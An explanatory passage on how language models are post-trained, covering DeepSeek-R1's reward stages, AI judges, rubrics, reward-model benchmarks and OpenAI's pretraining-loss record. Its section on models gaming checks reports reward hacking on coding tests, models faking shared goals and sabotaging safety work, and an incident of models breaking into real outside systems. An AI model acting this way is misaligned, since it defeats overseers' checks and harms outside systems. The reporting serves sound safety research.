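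R1-Zero still depended heavily on human text. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues believe this gave it the ability to write plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's later models provide some evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

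### Where R1 kept a preference reward

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. It was also weak at tasks it had not been trained on, such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages. It began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning that people had helped rewrite and check, then trained the model with verifiable rewards again. It then sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and retrained the base model on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards with two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

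DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons, about as many as OpenAI had used in the Reddit study, but an AI judge, the company's existing chat model DeepSeek-V3, made all of them. It compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The team averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer longer ones. The safety model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

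The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In the run they show, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with a simulated judge, here seen in a large model and detected by an outside test.

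| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions), % | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests), win rate | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests), score | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero's scores on the last three tests show how little its skill in mathematics carried over to ordinary requests. The final stage brought large gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard without harming mathematics or code, so a short period of preference training seems to have been safe here. But AI judges scored both tests, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's grading instructions to produce the 66,000 comparisons, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy those instructions. R1 also did well with human voters. A week after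 its release, it shared first place on Chatbot Arena in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

### Judges with written principles

DeepSeek's use of an AI judge followed an approach that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote a short list of principles for harmless behaviour. They had a language model criticise and revise its own answers using these principles, then trained it on the revisions. Next, they had a model compare pairs of answers by the same principles and trained a reward model on its choices, though people still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

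With a model as the judge, a person can write one sentence of instruction to guide any number of comparisons, and a developer who changes the sentence can produce new labels without hiring anyone. But the judge's own tendencies also affect the labels. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy is then trained on one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

A fixed list of principles also fits some questions badly, because a good poem and a good tax calculation have little in common. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles for each question. It then critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10.

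Their first experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. Gemma 2, a smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% in the same three conditions.

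The researchers then trained Gemma 2 to write better principles and critiques. They first trained it on examples of judgements that had picked the right answer, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the model gave the best answer the highest score and −1 when it did not. This treats judging as a task with a verifiable result, but the "correct" verdict usually comes from a dataset of preferences, so human comparisons are now used to train the judge rather than the policy.

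An ordinary reward model always gives the same answer the same score. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles each time, so it can judge the same answers repeatedly and add up the scores. Suppose one judgement gives two answers 7 points each. If two more judgements give the first answer 6 and 8 and the second 7 and 5, the totals of 21 and 19 break the tie. A second reward model, also built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, can filter out the judgements that look least reliable.

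The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with an ordinary reward model built from the same base model and compatible data. The overall figure is an average over four sets of comparisons, and the last column covers the set in which one answer is verifiably correct.

| Reward model or judge | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on verifiable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, 27B | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 69.9% | 59.8% |
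| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 judgements | 72.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 71.3% | 57.6% |

DeepSeek-GRM's overall accuracy with one judgement was 69.9% when it wrote principles and 67.5% when it did not. Yet the ordinary reward model was better at recognising correct answers, even when DeepSeek-GRM made 32 judgements. The gains were also small for the computation involved, since DeepSeek-GRM writes a page of text for each judgement, while an ordinary reward model calculates one number. Liu, Wang and colleagues left using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so these results do not show whether it trains better policies.

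Long reasoning seems to help a judge most when the question calls for it. On a sample of 300 general comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a judge than a smaller DeepSeek model trained for judging. In mathematics, however, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Libra* that judges that reasoned at length did better. They collected 3,740 answers to 204 difficult problems and asked judges to mark each one without seeing the solution. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would give 50%. Judges that reasoned at length were right 73.7% to 78.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% to 69.1% for the others.

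Even the best of those judges was wrong about one answer in five, far more often than an answer key would be. But such judges are attractive because they can mark problems with no known solution. Zhou and colleagues trained their own judges on problems with known solutions, and their experiments suggest that such judges can help a policy learn from problems without known solutions.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a checklist for marking an answer, usually with points for each item. It is more specific than a principle because its author can write it for a single prompt. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and a program adds up the points.

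Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan that would lose money on every sale, and a rubric awards each answer up to ten points, with a deduction for flattery. One answer frankly explains the problem, while the other praises the plan and suggests raising the price without saying why.

| Item | Points | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that each sale loses money | 5 | 5 | 0 |
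| Shows this with figures from the plan | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests a workable change | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Praises the plan without giving a reason | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | 8 | −1 |

Dividing by ten gives the frank answer a reward of 0.8. If the developer sets negative totals to zero, the flattering answer gets a reward of zero. Unlike a comparison, the rubric shows why the frank answer scored higher and what it still lacked. A user who enjoyed the praise might have chosen the flattering answer.

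The policy can still exploit what the rubric leaves out. An answer that listed twenty common faults in business plans, including this one, and then suggested a higher price would earn seven points, even though the reader would have trouble finding the fault that mattered. The developer could deduct points for irrelevant criticism, but the policy might then find another gap. The point values also depend on someone's view of what is important. If the workable change were worth eight points and the other two positive items one each, the flattering answer would outscore the other 5 to 2.

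Researchers were still working on these weaknesses in 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* compared rubric-based judges with other kinds. It sorted the judges' mistakes using an existing classification of rubric failures and added a category for mistakes with other causes, since a judge can misread an answer even when the rubric is sound. It also tried giving the judge written guidance on how to evaluate, developed on 500 example cases and tested on 1,263 others.

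### How well tests of reward models predict results

The cases in *Beyond Rubrics* come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public test of reward models. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

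The prompts cover six areas: factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions, and ties. An instruction might be to answer without using the letter "u", which a program can check. The ties are questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with only small differences among the correct ones. If it scored "red" much higher than "green", training would make the policy say "red" every time.

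In mid-2025 the best model, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Chinese company Skywork, scored 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini was better at mathematics, with 89.8% to Skywork's 77.6%, but worse at detecting off-topic answers. The hardest area was following precise instructions, where no leading model got more than about two thirds of cases right.

A test like this is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well the reward model performs in use. RewardBench 2 does this well for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, so the score accounted for about three quarters of the variation.

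RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Direct preference optimisation on the same kind of data had produced a model averaging 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the policy to about the level of direct preference optimisation.

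Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy a good reward model's training method, starting from their own model, instead of using the reward model itself. The difference from best-of-n makes sense because reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy's answers, and a fixed test cannot include answers the policy has not yet written.

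### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should move beyond human judgement altogether. They start from the shortage of good human text and the limits of imitation, and expect future systems to learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results.

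They object that a person who compares two answers usually judges them before anyone has acted on them. If a system proposes an unfamiliar method that would work better than the usual one, the person may mark it down, and the system will learn to avoid it. A reward based on the outcome doesn't have this limit. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated many millions more, using a proof checker to identify which attempts had worked.

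People would still have a role in Silver and Sutton's proposal. A user would set a goal, such as getting fitter, and the system would turn it into measurements, such as heart rate and hours of sleep. The user's occasional feedback would then correct the choice of measurements. A small amount of human judgement would direct a large amount of learning, which was also the aim of reward models.

R1 supports part of this argument. It improved greatly at mathematics without anyone judging its reasoning, and Guo and colleagues predict that machines will surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check. But they could not construct a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so for those they relied on supervised examples, with help from human annotators, and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

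Many other tasks have no check, or only a slow one. It may take years to learn whether legal advice was sound, and even then the outcome depends on much besides the advice. Measurements of real outcomes can also mislead. The thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update came from people using the product, so they were closer to experience than an annotator's comparison, but they still rewarded flattery.

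Methods that replace comparisons with principles or rubrics also depend on people's values. Someone has to decide that harmlessness matters, or that a business plan's main fault is worth five points. When DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles, preference data determines which principles its training rewards. These methods can greatly reduce the number of human judgements, but each remaining judgement affects far more of the model's behaviour.

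### When models game the check

Even an accurate check can reward bad reasoning, because most checks look only at the final result. Wang and colleagues warn that this can encourage guessing and invented reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of its attempts at a four-option question, always reaching the right option, and guesses at random on the others. It will be right 62.5% of the time, and one in five of the rewarded answers will be a guess. Sound reasoning is still rewarded more often than guessing, so training should favour it. On questions where the model never reasons soundly, however, the check rewards only lucky guesses.

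Coding tasks offer more ways to cheat. A program can pass by recognising the test cases, or sometimes by interfering with how they run, and it then gets the same reward as a real solution.

A study by Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that learning to cheat on coding tasks can affect a model's behaviour well beyond coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in unrelated tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, pretended to share its developers' goals, and sometimes sabotaged work on AI safety.

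Ordinary training with human feedback only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in conversations like those used in training, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. Human judgements had corrected the behaviour that people saw. Similarly, comparisons collected in one area may not cover another.

The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that a model that learns to cheat against its instructions may also learn to be the sort of system that breaks rules, and that permission removes this association. Mowshowitz expects the remedy to work for more capable models than the one in the study, though probably not for extremely advanced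 ones.

The researchers had made cheating likely by telling the model how to do it and choosing tasks where it would work. The study therefore shows that the wider effect can happen, but not how often it does in normal training. The effect does not seem to depend entirely on Anthropic's setup. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported some of the same effect outside a company's production training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their team, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also published its code and models.

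Developers had not solved the problem by late 2026. In tests of hacking skill that year, Claude models broke into real outside systems while pursuing their assigned targets. The models had been told that everything was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and said that it had not foreseen anything so severe from its pre-release checks. It found no single cause. The biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer models, probably because of changes to their training tasks. Anthropic added a test in which models cannot reach the assigned target by permitted means, but it wrote that reducing reward hacking was becoming harder.

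## OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2026: progress with and without better pretraining

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much one model can gain after pretraining, and OpenAI's models provide a longer record. In early 2025, evidence was growing that scaling up pretraining "may be hitting a wall" (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), and companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss had barely changed for almost three years while the models became much more capable, then began to fall quickly in 2026. These figures help separate progress due to better text prediction from progress due to everything else.

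### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from pretraining. To track pretraining directly, OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the resulting figures are ordinary pretraining losses.

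Since the loss is an average negative logarithm, a loss L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37%) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

These differences look small partly because most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose a new model raises the probability of one token in fifty from 0.1% to 50% and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss falls by only 0.12, even though predicting those tokens may require understanding the program.

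Pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, or from writing out a chain of reasoning before answering. If two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, the difference probably comes from something other than better next-token prediction.

### Almost three years at nearly the same loss

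Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had nearly the same loss. The main exception between them was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, roughly measures how much models improved. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table uses figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's own variant of the index.

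| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss. Epoch AI's own index puts o3 slightly lower, at 147, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. That changes the size of the gap a little and leaves the pattern intact.

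GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI improved its pretraining without training it to reason at length. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o but 12 points lower than o3. Some of the 10-point gain may come from newer post-training, so the better base model probably contributed less than 10 points.

OpenAI's models kept improving after o3. The company's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147.5 for o3-pro in June 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, still without much improvement in loss. Some of that gain may have come from using more computation per answer.

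*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Post-training in this period also included verifiable rewards and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). None of these comparisons isolates the effect of human preference data, and o3's largest advantages over GPT-4o were in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer.

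Some improvements in the base models might also not have shown up in the loss. For instance, if OpenAI had trained o3's base model on more mathematics, the model's loss on the company's code might hardly have changed.

The gains were uneven too. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of ability and found none in the one based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. On that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which would explain why progress there did not speed up.

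### The fall in loss in 2026

The research group METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed 13 of OpenAI's models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

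The slower line averages over two different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by only about 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3, and rapidly after that.

The fall may have happened because AI had begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and it may already have started helping. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, nicknamed Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements and use computing power that it had previously been unable to put into pretraining.

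If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. That average is a fall of about 0.04 a year, from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026. The published losses can't show which explanation is right, because both predict a sudden fall. But catching up should end once OpenAI has used its backlog of improvements, while a real acceleration in research should continue.

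In a short note of 5 December 2026, METR researchers observed that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index, both measures of overall ability, began rising faster at the break in the loss. They suggested that ability depends both on how well a model predicts the next token and on how well it uses many tokens to reason, and that OpenAI's models improved at these two things at different times. From 2024 to 2025, better use of long reasoning could have raised scores while the loss stood still. In 2026 the base models improved, and the combined trend stayed roughly straight. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

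### How far to trust the loss figures

OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The sample may also favour recent models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that developers now emphasise code more in training, so part of the fall could reflect that shift rather than a general improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but does not rule it out.

The published figures also may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the old method splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A model that assigns the whole piece the same probability as before will have the same total loss, but its loss per token will rise from 0.91 to 0.96. If OpenAI did not adjust for this, there was some progress during the apparent stall between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the figures don't show.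 The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is safer because both use the newer method.

It is also unclear how much a given fall in loss matters, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. Some of what programmers write, such as an arbitrary variable name, is impossible to predict. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 48% of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but only 25% if it were 0.3.

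### Anthropic's loss curve

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that companies agree on limits based on loss and not pass them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had caught up. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but raised several objections to using it as a limit.

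One objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their ability scores were 130, 133 and 140. Developers could also change the loss without changing the model's ability much, by adjusting the training mix or the test format. A limit on loss would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

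Anthropic measured its loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Evidently not every leading developer went through a long stall like OpenAI's at the time, which fits gw's account of a company catching up.

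In a 2026 comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist noted that each company's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The 2024 change coincided with OpenAI's first reasoning models. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning caused both speedups, though others attribute Anthropic's to coding agents that help with AI research.

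### The split in open-weight models

Comparing a few models from one company leaves a lot to chance. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post of November 2026, used 19 open-weight reasoning models from several developers. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Because their base models were public too, Ivanov could measure every loss on the same text, correct for differences in tokens, and fit a straight-line formula:

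ability score = constant + b · (loss of the base model) + c · (release date)

The coefficient c estimates how much ability rises per year when the loss stays the same. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall (35% to 75%). Ivanov is not sure that the result would carry over to the leading closed models, but if it did, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

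Ivanov got similar results measuring the loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material. This offers some reassurance about Ord's objection, although Ivanov studied different models from those in OpenAI's record.

The 52% includes more than post-training, because the release date stands in for every improvement over time that the loss did not capture, including verifiable rewards, distillation, longer reasoning and perhaps training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. If loss is an imperfect measure of a base model's quality, some progress in pretraining will also be counted in c, making the estimate for everything else too high. The formula can't separate pretraining from everything else very precisely, because there are only 19 models and their losses tended to improve over the same 18 months.

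The gain from GPT-4o to o3, 22 points in 11 months, was about three and a half times as fast as Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year. But that gain includes the move to long reasoning, which GPT-4o did not use, whereas all 19 of Ivanov's models were reasoning models. The first move to long reasoning apparently gave a large gain that later improvements to the same approach have not repeated.

### Whether post-training adds ability or brings it out

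OpenAI's record shows that models can become more capable without better pretraining, but it doesn't show where the extra ability comes from. One view is that pretraining supplies it and post-training only makes it available. In Raschka's version, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. The other view is that reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities. The answer affects how much text matters, because if post-training only brings out existing ability, its gains must eventually run out unless pretraining improves.

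*LIMA* (2023) concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of answer to use. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged its answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback 65% of the time.

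However, the test used mostly everyday requests and measured which answers people preferred. Results from the small InstructGPT had already shown that people can strongly prefer a model's answers even when its knowledge has hardly changed. *LIMA* supports the claim that a good conversational style needs little data, but it provides little evidence on whether long training on hard problems can add skill.

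Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined hard problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and versions trained with verifiable rewards many attempts at each problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

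1 − (1 − p)^k

In a made-up example, the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Average share solved, base model | Average share solved, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 57% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more problems over many attempts. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. By contrast, a model trained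 through distillation, on a stronger model's reasoning, could solve problems that its own base model could not, which makes sense because the stronger model's answers are new text to the weaker one.

The most obvious objection to the method is that many attempts allow lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, and guessing can't explain their results in coding, where a program has to pass tests. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that stricter standard, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on two years of AIME problems,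 even with very many attempts. Estimates of how often base models truly solve the hardest problems therefore depend partly on who or what checks the reasoning.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. On some kinds of puzzle, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model often succeeded. Reinforcement learning added the most new ability where the original model was weakest. In some areas of mathematics, where the original model was already strong, the trained model did only slightly better, or even worse, when both had many attempts. The original model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it was not a plain base model.

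*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) suggests how reinforcement learning could build new skills from old ones. The researchers first taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model became better at combining three or more, which it had not practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this improvement.

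Combining skills can raise a model's chance of success from negligible to useful. Suppose that a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any experiment to detect. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the solution 35% of the time. In practice, it has gained the ability to solve the problem, even if training only made it more reliable at steps it already knew.

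The starting model still limits what reinforcement learning can do. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), researchers trained small models on artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities when the problems were just beyond what they could already do and pretraining had included at least a little relevant material. Bansal and colleagues' 2026 experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model support the second condition, since more mathematical text in pretraining greatly increased what reinforcement learning could achieve.

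OpenAI's record since then is also consistent with an important role for pretraining. Its models had years of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while the loss was near 0.9, but the groundbreaking results in mathematics began only when the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. However, post-training improved over the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show that the better base model produced these results. OpenAI has not published a direct test, which would apply the newest post-training to an older base model such as GPT-4o's.

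### Whether text is the limit

The shortage of text that Epoch AI forecast seems not to have caused OpenAI's stall, since Anthropic's loss kept falling during the same years and OpenAI's fell sharply once the company resolved its difficulties. Neither company has said how much of its training material people wrote and how much models generated, so the loss curves don't show whether new human text was still driving progress.

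Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much improvements in training text had contributed to earlier progress. They paired public model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on these combinations, and compared their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were largely independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44.

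Training text improved because developers collected more of the web and selected from it better. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, developers were drawing on crawls of the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would most improve a model. Both methods have limits, because people are not producing another web's worth of text and selection from the same pages can improve only up to a point.

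Selecting better text may also help large models less than small ones. A small model has little capacity, so every poor page takes the place of something more useful, but a large one may be able to learn from mediocre text as well. Heavy filtering also uses up scarce text faster. The developer has to repeat what remains many times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of repetitions work less well than a larger collection of lower average quality. They also stress that, besides saving computation, many better model designs made it possible to train very large models at all, which a test on small models can't show.

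Other methods get more from a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues found that enlarging a model and repeating the text eventually made its predictions worse, because it began to memorise. Much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling the parameters towards zero, prevented this, and the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then kept improving on the same 200 million tokens, and averaging the predictions of several models helped further.

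Running several models for every answer would take a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one model, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group. It kept 83% of the benefit of combining models. They also used their methods to train an existing model on mathematical text, and matched the result of ordinary training on 17.5 times as much text.

For pretraining from scratch, the methods reduced the amount of text needed about fivefold, which would postpone a shortage by a little over two years if the ideal amount of text keeps doubling every year. This would come on top of the gain from repeating text, because the standard recipe used for comparison already allowed for repetition. However, the estimate depends on the methods working at much larger scale. Llama 3 was trained on 75,000 times as much text as these experiments used. The researchers predict from fitted curves that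 the saving will persist, but they had no results near that scale.
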